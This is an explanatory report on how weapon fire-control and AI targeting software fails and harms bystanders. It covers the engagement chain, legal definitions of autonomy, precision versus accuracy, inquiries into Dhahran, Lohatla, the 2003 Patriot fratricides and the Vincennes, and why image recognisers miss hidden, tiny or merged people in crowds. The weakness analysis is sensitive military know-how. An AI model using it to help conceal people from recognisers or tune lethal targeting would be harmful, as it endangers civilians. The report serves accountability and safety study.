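# How AI fire-control and targeting software can malfunction and harm bystanders, and how it is tested

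## What does fire-control software do, and what counts as a malfunction?

Fire-control software turns sensor data into a tracked, identified target and governs whether and where a weapon fires. Warships, air-defence batteries and attack drones all carry some version of it. Much of this work was automatic long before machine learning arrived. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against missiles at close range, went through operational tests in 1977 and entered production in 1978. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the gun automates search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing, kill assessment and cease-fire, which separate systems usually performed.

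The newer part is the recogniser, the machine-learning component that detects objects in sensor data and classifies them as, for example, "truck" or "person". The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) traces the technique's spread to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its nearest rival in an image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points.

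In this report, a bystander is a person near a weapon or its target who is not a lawful or intended target. This includes the weapon's own crew in a training accident. An unintended engagement is the use of force against a person or object that the operator did not intend to attack. Bystanders die in unintended engagements, but they also die in engagements that went exactly as the operator intended, so a bystander's death does not by itself show that the software malfunctioned.

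### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins with a radar, camera or heat sensor repeatedly measuring the scene. Conventional code then cleans up the measurements and attaches a time and a position to each. If the clock is wrong or the sensor mount is misaligned, the error carries into every later step.

Detection means determining whether anything is there. An older radar system can apply a fixed rule, such as requiring an echo to stand out from the background by a set margin. Such rules fail on camera images, because a vehicle half under trees has no single brightness or outline, so engineers turned to recognisers trained on examples.

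Tracking links successive detections into a track of one moving object. The software predicts where the object will be next and matches the next detection to that prediction. This is mostly conventional arithmetic, though the National Academies list both tracking and identification among the military uses of AI. The Phalanx uses one radar for search and another for tracking, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Tracking can go wrong even when every detection is correct. When two vehicles pass close together, the software may swap their tracks and apply one vehicle's label to the other.

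Identification assigns the tracked object to a class. Simpler systems compare its heat, movement, shape or speed with a stored target profile. A recogniser instead learns its classes from examples. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes training on thousands of images to pick out broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". Both methods output only a class, so information about who owns a truck or who is riding in it must come from another source.

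Conventional code and hardware normally control whether the weapon is permitted to fire. The program checks that an operator has consented (or has switched on a mode that needs no further consent), that the target is within the permitted sector, and that no inhibit is in place. An inhibit is a device or software condition that blocks firing unless someone deliberately and correctly removes it.

The next step is guidance, which means aiming a gun or steering a drone or missile. The Phalanx gun's fire-control system tracks both the incoming target and its own outgoing rounds, so it can correct its aim as it fires. Computer vision is now used for guidance too. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the Russian V2U attack drone compares live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so it depends less on satellite navigation.

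The last function is abort. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a system to end an engagement or obtain more input from the operator if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), asks states to ensure that people can deactivate such weapons in time, or that the weapons carry a mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves. A cease-fire command stops a gun from firing more rounds but doesn't affect those already in the air, while a guided munition may still be able to turn away after launch.

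Each step treats the previous step's output as correct unless engineers have built in a cross-check. If the recogniser labels a bus as a military truck, the tracker will accurately follow the bus and the guidance code will accurately steer to it, so most of the software will have worked correctly.

### Who makes the last choice of target

Systems with the same functions can divide the work between people and software very differently. The most important difference for bystanders is whether a person or the software makes the final choice of a specific target.

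In decision support, software proposes or ranks targets and a person approves them. Israel's military says it works this way, according to Outlook India (2026). It says that data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference information, human analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Decision-support software may have no connection to the weapon, and hours can pass between its proposal and the strike.

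In a second arrangement, the operator picks out one object, and the software tracks it and steers the weapon through the final approach. Ukraine's defence ministry reported interceptor drones of this sort in June 2026. The operator selects an incoming attack drone and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor does much of the rest. American policy classifies such systems as semi-autonomous weapons. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that search for their target only after launch, provided that the crew's procedures maximize the likelihood that only the chosen target is in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. With those missiles, the claim that a person chose the target depends partly on how carefully the crew judged the scene before launch.

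Under autonomous selection, a person activates the weapon, perhaps after setting an area and a type of target, and the system can then select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a system is called an autonomous weapon system. The drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 was one if the Ukrainian investigators are right. The Phalanx is also one in its automatic mode, which shows that autonomy does not require AI. A drone that uses AI only to navigate is not autonomous in this sense.

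Diplomats have spent years debating where an operator's choice ends and a system's choice begins. On 4 September 2026, the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. Shortly before the adoption, the chair gave his interpretation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that the people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they have identified a particular formation themselves, but that the system has chosen if they have named only a class and it determines which members to attack. He added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Under the earlier rolling text, a weapon does not stop being autonomous just because a person set the parameters of its targets.

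A weapon with a manual override still counts as autonomous. American policy calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Until recently, supervision and a careful choice of place did much to protect bystanders. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) observes that militaries have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often with a person watching, but warns that these constraints are loosening. A drone that searches a town for fuel tanks poses a very different risk from a gun that fires automatically at fast objects over open sea, even if a lawyer would put both in the same category.

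### How engineers count a recogniser's errors

A recogniser attaches a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1, to each object it reports. A score of 0.9 can safely be read as "right nine times in ten" only if somebody has compared the scores with what was really there, under similar conditions. People set the threshold, which is the score above which the software treats a report as a target.

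For a given threshold, each object in view falls into one of four categories. The example below uses invented numbers and has 1,000 objects, 50 of which are military trucks.

| | The recogniser reports a military truck | The recogniser reports none |
|---|---|---|
| A military truck is there | Correct detection: 45 | Missed detection: 5 |
| No military truck is there | False alarm: 15 | Correct rejection: 935 |

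A false alarm is a report of a target where there is none, and a missed detection is a real target that goes unreported. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real. Here, 45 of the 60 reported targets are real, so precision is 75 per cent and one report in four is wrong. Yet the recogniser classified 980 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy. Precision is more informative for anyone standing near the weapon, because the weapon acts on reports.

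Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. If a stricter setting produced 38 correct detections and 4 false alarms, precision would rise to about 90 per cent, but missed detections would rise from 5 to 12. The better setting depends on the consequences of each error, since a missed detection may be fatal for the crew of a ship under missile attack, while the danger to a family in a parked van comes from a false alarm.

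All of these measures have two limits. First, they describe performance on a particular body of data, and the National Academies point out that such statistics are not a reliable guide to performance in operation unless the data represent the conditions in which the system will work. Second, they measure agreement with a label. A recogniser that reports "truck" counts as correct even if the truck is civilian, and precision does not measure whether bystanders are near a real target.

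### Five ways a bystander comes to harm

Suppose a guided munition kills the passengers of a civilian bus. At least five explanations would fit.

The software or hardware may have had a fault. For example, a programming error might give the guidance unit the coordinates of an earlier target, or a damaged sensor might send false measurements. In such cases, some part of the system does not meet its specification, and an engineer who finds that part can in principle demonstrate the fault to others.

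A learned component can make an error even when its code is correct and runs as written, and nothing has broken. For example, the recogniser may label a bus as a military truck because of what it learned from its training examples. The software may then record this error as a normal, high-confidence detection.

The input data may also be wrong or out of date. The Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The software finds the right bus, but the information that made it a target is out of date. The Red Cross uses this case to argue for limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their status is far less likely to change between the decision to strike and the impact.

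The munition may have been aimed at a proper target, such as an armoured vehicle further along the road, and either landed short or hit the vehicle with a blast that reached the bus. Every weapon has some scatter and some radius of effect, and both can kill bystanders even when the target is correct. People can also enter the area after the operator has committed the weapon.

Finally, the software may have done what its user wanted. A commander may have known that the passengers were civilians and attacked them, which is a crime. Or the commander may have expected some civilian deaths and judged the military gain to be worth them, which the law of war permits within limits.

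In the strict sense a malfunction is a failure of the system to perform the function its makers intended, given the inputs it received. A software or hardware fault plainly qualifies. So does the recogniser's mistake, since the makers built it to tell buses from military trucks and it did not. Stale data, ordinary scatter and a deliberate decision do not qualify, because in all of those cases a perfectly working system would have killed the same people. (If the munition landed short because a fin had broken, the cause is a hardware fault after all.)

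The recogniser's mistake is the one case that might not count as a malfunction. A manufacturer might argue that a recogniser sold with a known false-alarm rate is performing to specification as long as it stays within that rate. This argument has some merit, but it shifts responsibility to whoever accepted the rate and set the threshold, because they also accepted that some reports would be wrong. A learned error is then the immediate cause of the harm, and their decision is an underlying cause.

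Official terms are looser than the strict sense of "malfunction". American policy defines a "failure" as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, and lists malfunction as only one possible cause, along with human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Its definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. A military spokesman can therefore truthfully say that a weapon did not malfunction even when the strike was a failure by the military's own definition.

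Investigators often cannot tell the five causes apart at first, because the crater and the casualties can look the same in all of them. The attacking military holds most of the information that would distinguish them: the sensor image at the moment of identification, the confidence score, the threshold and software version in use, the age of the intelligence, and the order itself. Outsiders can recover at best part of this from wreckage. In the Zaporizhzhia case, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, experts inferred autonomy partly from missing remote-control antennas and from readable code that listed classes of object to attack. Such evidence helps show how a drone chose its target, but much less about what its senders knew of the people nearby. Investigators usually have less evidence than this. Anews'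 *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack, so an outside investigator may have to start without knowing whether a person or the software chose the target.

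## What did accidents with older automated weapons show?

Investigators did obtain this kind of evidence for some older accidents, and some of their findings are public. The four cases below date from 1988 to 2007, and 330 people died in them. None involved machine learning. In three of them, an automated weapon killed civilians or people on its own side. In the fourth, at Dhahran in 1991, a battery failed to fire at a missile, which then hit a barracks.

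### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The battery protecting the nearby air base never fired its Patriots, which are radar-guided missiles that shoot down aircraft and other missiles.

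GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit agency, traces the failure to the way the Patriot's computer handled time. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a missile's position, the program converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. Binary cannot express 0.1 exactly because the digits repeat forever, like those of one-third in decimal. The computer cut them off to fit a 24-bit register (a temporary store for one number).

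The published figures fit a 24-bit register with 23 binary places and one bit for the sign. With 23 places, the smallest unit is 1/8,388,608 of a second. Each clock tick was one-tenth of a second, or 838,860.8 units, but the register could hold only 838,860. The computer therefore lost 0.8 of a unit, about 0.000000095 seconds, at every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, which brings the loss to about 0.34 seconds.

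A third of a second matters because of how the Patriot confirmed a target. When the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the program used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then drew a "range gate" around that position and ignored everything outside it. Only an object that turned up inside the gate counted as a Scud. GAO calculated how far the gate drifted from the target as the clock error grew:

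| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts are for a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. The program must have compared times with different errors, because equal errors would have cancelled out, but GAO does not explain this step. Army officials said that tracking failed once the gate had shifted by half its width, which takes about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far and the program was checking empty sky.

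The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place for days. Israeli crews recorded their systems' performance, and on 11 February the US Army received their data, which showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. American commanders had declined to use the same portable recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

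Army officials thought the long Israeli runs were unusual, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. The Israeli data showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours, which by simple proportion means 50 per cent after 20 hours, but the officials did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

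The cause of the tracking failure is not seriously disputed. GAO examined the program's instructions itself, and the officials involved generally agreed with its account. The reason the upgrade was delayed is less certain. Army officials blamed wartime transport, but Ding (2024) says in *Machine Failing*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, that the upgrade did not get priority because specialists doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long. It is also uncertain whether a correct clock would have saved the barracks. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that the Scuds of 1991 broke up in flight, which made them harder to hit.

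### Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa. Their crews were firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away, on the battery's first day with live ammunition. According to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, he said, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst down the line. Nine soldiers died. Lekota reported 15 injured, while ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported 14.

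Accounts conflict on how many shots the gun fired and how fast. The minister's published statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), reporting the same speech, gives one-eighth of a second for those shots. That would mean at least 120 shots a second from one barrel, which is implausible for a cannon of this size. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. An early Mail & Guardian report of hundreds of shells matches none of these accounts. In all the later accounts, the burst lasted no more than two seconds, which left the soldiers along the line almost no time to react.

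The software came under suspicion within days. ITWeb quoted Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company that had worked on the army's air-defence upgrades in the 1990s. Young said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials, and had heard that the manufacturer had warned that this model was not designed for fully automatic control. He suspected faulty software combined with missing interlocks, the safeguards that prevent a weapon from firing in an unsafe state. He knew the upgrade programmes at first hand, but he was describing trials from a decade earlier and had not examined the gun that killed the soldiers.

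Others suspected a mechanical fault from the start. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* reported that the army's spokesman assumed one, and that Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at Jane's, suggested a jammed shell might have set off other ammunition and spun the turret.

The military board of inquiry also found a mechanical failure, though a different one. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that the board concluded a connection had broken between the hand-motor selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. The board's technical committee learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. According to Engelbrecht, the police also concluded that the cause was mechanical and ruled out software and human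 negligence.

The mechanical explanation is much better supported. Sheared pins in other guns are physical evidence of a shared weakness. The crews had also set all eight guns to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and then clamp the barrel in position. Computerised firing boundaries apply only in electric mode, so a software error is a poor explanation for the swing.

A broken connection explains how the gun could turn, but not why nothing stopped it. Young said after the finding that the end-stops, which block a gun from turning beyond a set arc, had apparently not been in place, and he called this negligence. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, raised a similar question about the gun's static safety pins, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. The board's full report might answer these questions, but the public has only the board's conclusion, without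 the reasoning behind it. The ministry had the report by January 2008 but had not published it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), and Groenewald was still demanding its release under a later minister.

### Three Patriot incidents, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into one of these losses, a Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As the pilot began his descent, a Patriot battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmissions) flying straight towards the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer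 automatically with a code, but received no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The Patriot's rules for classifying targets were a large part of the problem. Its computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, using criteria broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

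The identification check might still have saved the aircraft, but it failed in two ways. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit showed no warning of it. The aircraft might also have answered an unencrypted query, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their training had concentrated on reacting quickly and trusting the system, with little on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the battery's crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

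About two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that destroyed its radar-guided system, but caused no casualties. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Ding links this error to "ghost tracks", false missile trajectories that could appear when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft. If all three groups of operators relied on tracks with the same flaw, their agreement was only weak evidence that the jet was a missile.

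The Defense Science Board reviewed all three incidents. It found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. It described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

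With so few enemy missiles among so many friendly aircraft, even a very small error rate produces fatal mistakes. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But if the nine missiles and the two aircraft are taken as the Patriots' targets, two of the eleven were friendly, which is a precision of about 82 per cent. (Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but that includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.)

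Exactly how the blame divides between people and software remains unclear. The crew who shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, but they based their decision on the computer's classification. Researchers call the reluctance to question such an output automation bias. The two aircraft inquiries also looked at different parts of a larger system. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to identify exact causes, and its full report is classified.

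### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system automated much of the work of classifying targets and assigning weapons to them. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. According to Ding, the decision to fire came four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

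The Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. By that account, the software did not malfunction in the strict sense.

The display made the mistake easier, though. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. During combat, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, told Ding that he had pressed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of the system. He was recalling an argument he lost, and nobody can establish that the indicator would have changed the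 crew's decision.

Investigators have never settled why the crew believed the aircraft was descending. Early inquiries emphasized "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress expect an attack and unconsciously reinterpret the evidence to match. Later work put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Someone may have misread the airliner's decreasing range as its altitude.

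Another possible explanation for the Vincennes crew's belief that the airliner was descending is that they read data for a different aircraft. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed a sequence in which Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number to one entered by another ship, then gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew looked up the old number, the system would have returned correct data on the Navy aircraft, which was descending. If this happened, Aegis gave accurate data on each track but still left the crew misinformed about the airliner, because operators received no alert that its number had changed. That would weaken the claim that Aegis worked properly.

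### Three theories of military accidents

Scholars disagree about whether such accidents have a common cause. Ding compares three theories, mainly using the Vincennes, the 2003 Patriot incidents and a 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, and discusses Dhahran more briefly. Lohatla is not among his cases, so it offers some check on his conclusions.

According to normal accidents theory, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such a system interact in ways people cannot foresee, and a small problem spreads before anyone can intervene. The organisation running it needs central control to handle fast-moving problems, but it also needs people on the spot to make decisions about unfamiliar ones, and it cannot fully provide both. The theory therefore predicts accidents from new and surprising combinations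 of events.

The loss of the F/A-18 fits this description well, since the ghost tracks came from an interaction between radars that each worked. The exchange of track numbers on the Vincennes would fit too, if it occurred. The Tornado's loss also required several failures to coincide, and a working encrypted IFF would have prevented it. But the IFF weakness was already known from exercises, and Ding cites evidence that operational tests had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Dhahran fits badly because its clock error grew by the same amount every hour, which made it highly predictable. The sheared pin also fits badly because it was a simple mechanical failure.

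A rival school of researchers studies "high reliability organisations", such as the crews of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, which have run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. These researchers credit habits such as learning from small failures and deferring to whoever has the most expertise, regardless of rank, and they argue that accidents happen when an organisation lacks those habits.

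GAO's timeline suggests that a better organisational culture could have prevented the Dhahran failure, although Ding argues that it could not, because the failure came from a gap between the Army's users and the software's developers. The Army had the Israeli measurements two weeks before the attack, and an instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the range gate on target without new software. An organisation that treated small anomalies as warnings would probably have sent that instruction. Lohatla also supports the view that culture matters, since the army there found the sheared pins in ten guns only after nine deaths.

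The theory is less good at explaining accidents in which the crew had little chance of correcting the machine. A more experienced Patriot crew would still have had only a minute to decide, with an incomplete air picture and no IFF reply. Ding calls the Patriot crews relatively inexperienced, but the British inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado was fully trained and that the training itself was at fault. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to software and displays as well as to training.

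Ding's own explanation, software development lifecycle theory, traces accidents to how the software was developed years earlier. The US military has typically bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which contractors fix the requirements first and then design, build and test in sequence. Its users see the system late, when basic changes are expensive. Ding expects this process to produce confusing displays, hazards that nobody discovers because developers don't know how crews will use the system, and known problems that stay unfixed. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage.

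Each of these results appears in the cases. The Aegis display was awkward. The Patriot's developers did not expect batteries to run for days, and the IFF problem persisted through repeated exercises. Jaffe says the Navy reviewed the Aegis requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Ding also points out that official inquiries tend not to examine the design process. The 153-page Fogarty report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

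The theory explains where several hazards came from, but Ding's evidence cannot show that the waterfall process makes accidents more likely. If most military software was developed that way, so was most of the military software that caused no accidental deaths. A proper test would compare accident rates under different methods. Ding's one case of a different method is a flight-planning tool used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers repaired it within 12 hours with help from its users. However, the evacuation was a single operation lasting 17 days, and the tool did not control a weapon. Ding acknowledges both limits.

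A theory about software development does not apply directly to the Lohatla accident, because the board blamed a mechanical part. A broader version, that accidents happen when makers and users fail to share information, fits well because the manufacturer did not report the earlier pin failure. But that version could cover almost any accident involving a purchased machine, and it overlaps heavily with the idea that good organisations learn from small failures.

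The three theories can also describe different stages of one accident. Poor development may leave a system too complex to understand, and poor training may leave its crew unable to cope with it. In every case, someone had noticed a relevant weakness beforehand: the Israeli crews, the gun's manufacturer, those who ran the Patriot exercises, and Jaffe at RCA. This is evidence against treating the accidents as simply inevitable. But hindsight makes such warnings seem clearer than they were, because investigators search for them only after an accident and rarely count the warnings that were not followed by one.

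One piece of Ding's evidence largely avoids that problem. Congressional auditors reviewed the testing of Aegis and five other systems, and they did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the Vincennes fired. They found that test crews could work out the general direction, timing and type of the simulated threats in advance. But the auditors were criticising how realistic the trials were, and Ding does not report that they identified the missing altitude indicator.

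## Why do learned recognisers make more dangerous errors in crowded places?

Investigators could trace the older accidents to a specific fault, such as a truncated clock reading or a sheared pin. They usually can't do this with a recogniser's mistake, because its cause lies in millions of numbers that training adjusted. Engineers therefore study such mistakes statistically, by running the recogniser on pictures that people have already labelled and counting how often its answers differ from the labels.

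Two kinds of mistake endanger bystanders. The recogniser may label a civilian as a target, or it may miss people standing near a real target, so whoever decides to fire will underestimate how many people are nearby. Both mistakes are more likely in crowded places, where each one can also harm more people.

Most public measurements come from civilian research on driverless cars and camera drones, which tests whether software can find people at all. Those results are relevant to counting bystanders, since the task is the same and the neural networks are of the same general kind. They are much less relevant to telling a fighter from a civilian, because the civilian datasets do not label people as one or the other. The exact error rates also do not apply to military recognisers, which have different cameras and training data and may have to work through smoke and dust. But a cause of error in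 the picture itself, such as one person hiding another, will affect any camera.

### People hidden behind other people

A recogniser responds to learned patterns, such as the outline of a head and shoulders above a pair of legs. When one person stands behind another, the front person's body covers part of that pattern. The score for the hidden person drops, and if it falls below the threshold, the software doesn't detect them.

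*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists published results for detectors from 2018 to 2022 on a standard set of street pictures. The detectors missed between 8.7 and 11 per cent of pedestrians who were at least 65 per cent visible, and between 33 and 53 per cent of those who were less visible. Each figure averages the miss rate over nine threshold settings, from one false alarm per hundred pictures to one per picture. Researchers usually compare detectors on the more visible group, so the main figure leaves out many of the people in a crowd.

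Newer software has the same weakness. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used detector on pictures of German roads and found that it missed 27 per cent of largely hidden pedestrians, against 3 per cent of fully visible ones. The study also tried three standard remedies: adding distance estimates, covering parts of the training pictures, and steering the network towards the visible parts of a body. None of these improved detection on unfamiliar data in the configurations tested, though some were trained only once.

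One proposed method flags people who are partly hidden. It estimates a pedestrian's distance twice, once from the height of the box the detector has drawn around them and once from a depth map, which records the distance to the nearest surface. If something stands in front of the pedestrian, the second estimate comes out too short. In one picture, the box gave 20.8 metres and the depth map gave 13.6. Given one largely hidden pedestrian and one fully visible one, the method correctly picks out the hidden one about 91 per cent of the time. But it needs a box, so it cannot flag anyone the detector has missed.

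*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several pedestrian detectors and found that hiding any joint, from ankle to shoulder, significantly raised the miss rate. The detectors were also more likely to miss people standing side-on or with their legs together. A typical hard case is someone behind a parked car with only the head and upper body showing, which is how people sheltering from gunfire would often look.

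All of these pictures come from cameras near street level. When a drone looks steeply down, people hide each other less, but roofs, awnings and trees hide them more. The figures are therefore most relevant to sensors on vehicles and to drones flying low on their final approach.

### People a few pixels across

Objects seen from high up can span only a few pixels. *TOGBench* (2026), a study of small objects in aerial pictures, explains that so few pixels give little information about an object's appearance, and that the object is easily lost in the background.

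Aerial datasets contain many such objects. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that the average person in VisDrone, a standard set of drone pictures, fills 0.044 per cent of the frame. In a frame of 1,916 by 1,078 pixels, that is about 900 pixels, or a square 30 pixels on a side. The smallest people fill about three pixels in total. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of all objects in VisDrone, including vehicles and bicycles, cover less area than a square 32 pixels on a side.

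Processing then discards some of the detail the camera captured. Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, shrank every VisDrone picture to 640 by 640 pixels before analysis. In a picture originally about three times that width, a 30-pixel person would shrink to about 10 pixels. Their detector found 41 per cent of the people in the test pictures. Only 57.4 per cent of its reports were correct, although they describe it as highly reliable when it reports a person. Some of the incorrect reports will have been badly placed boxes around real people, which the scoring counts as errors.

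Sarmah and colleagues used the smallest model in its family, and a larger one would probably do better. The model did much better in their own flight tests, over a university campus at 16 to 25 metres, than on the test pictures. The drone's processor was too weak to run even this small model, so they sent the video to a workstation on the ground. A weapon that has to recognise objects after losing its radio link cannot do this, so its designers may have to use a smaller model than the best available.

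Small differences in pixels also decide what someone appears to be holding. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an early episode in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, though the two sometimes differed by only three pixels. The algorithms could not. The programme had wanted to distinguish men, women and children, but Microsoft, one of the suppliers, reduced the classes to "people" and "vehicles". Manson, who has written a book about Maven, stresses that this early case does not represent today's algorithms.

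### Merged people and swapped tracks

Many detectors first propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then remove the duplicates. They keep the box with the highest score and delete any other box whose overlap with it exceeds a set limit, commonly 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

In a crowd, an overlapping box may belong to a second person. Suppose two people each fill a box 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, and one stands almost directly behind the other, 15 pixels to the side. The boxes share a strip 35 pixels wide and together span 65 pixels, so the overlap is 35/65, or 0.54. The program deletes the lower-scoring box and reports one person. If the offset were 20 pixels, about six centimetres more at this scale, the overlap would be 30/70, or 0.43, and the program would keep both boxes.

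Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep both people, but it would also leave more duplicate boxes on people standing alone. Sarmah and colleagues saw such duplicates in a crowded plaza. Counting one person twice is safer for bystanders than missing someone. No single limit suits both an empty road and a market, and *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) confirms that the choice directly affects results in crowds.

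Some newer detectors avoid this kind of pruning, but a network can also merge people at an earlier stage. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) compared maps of where detectors respond in pictures from CrowdHuman, a dataset that averages about 23 overlapping people per picture, according to *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries* (2025). The baseline detector's response tended to merge neighbouring pedestrians into one diffuse blob. The comparison used selected pictures, so it does not show how often this happens, and the researchers were presenting an improved detector of their own.

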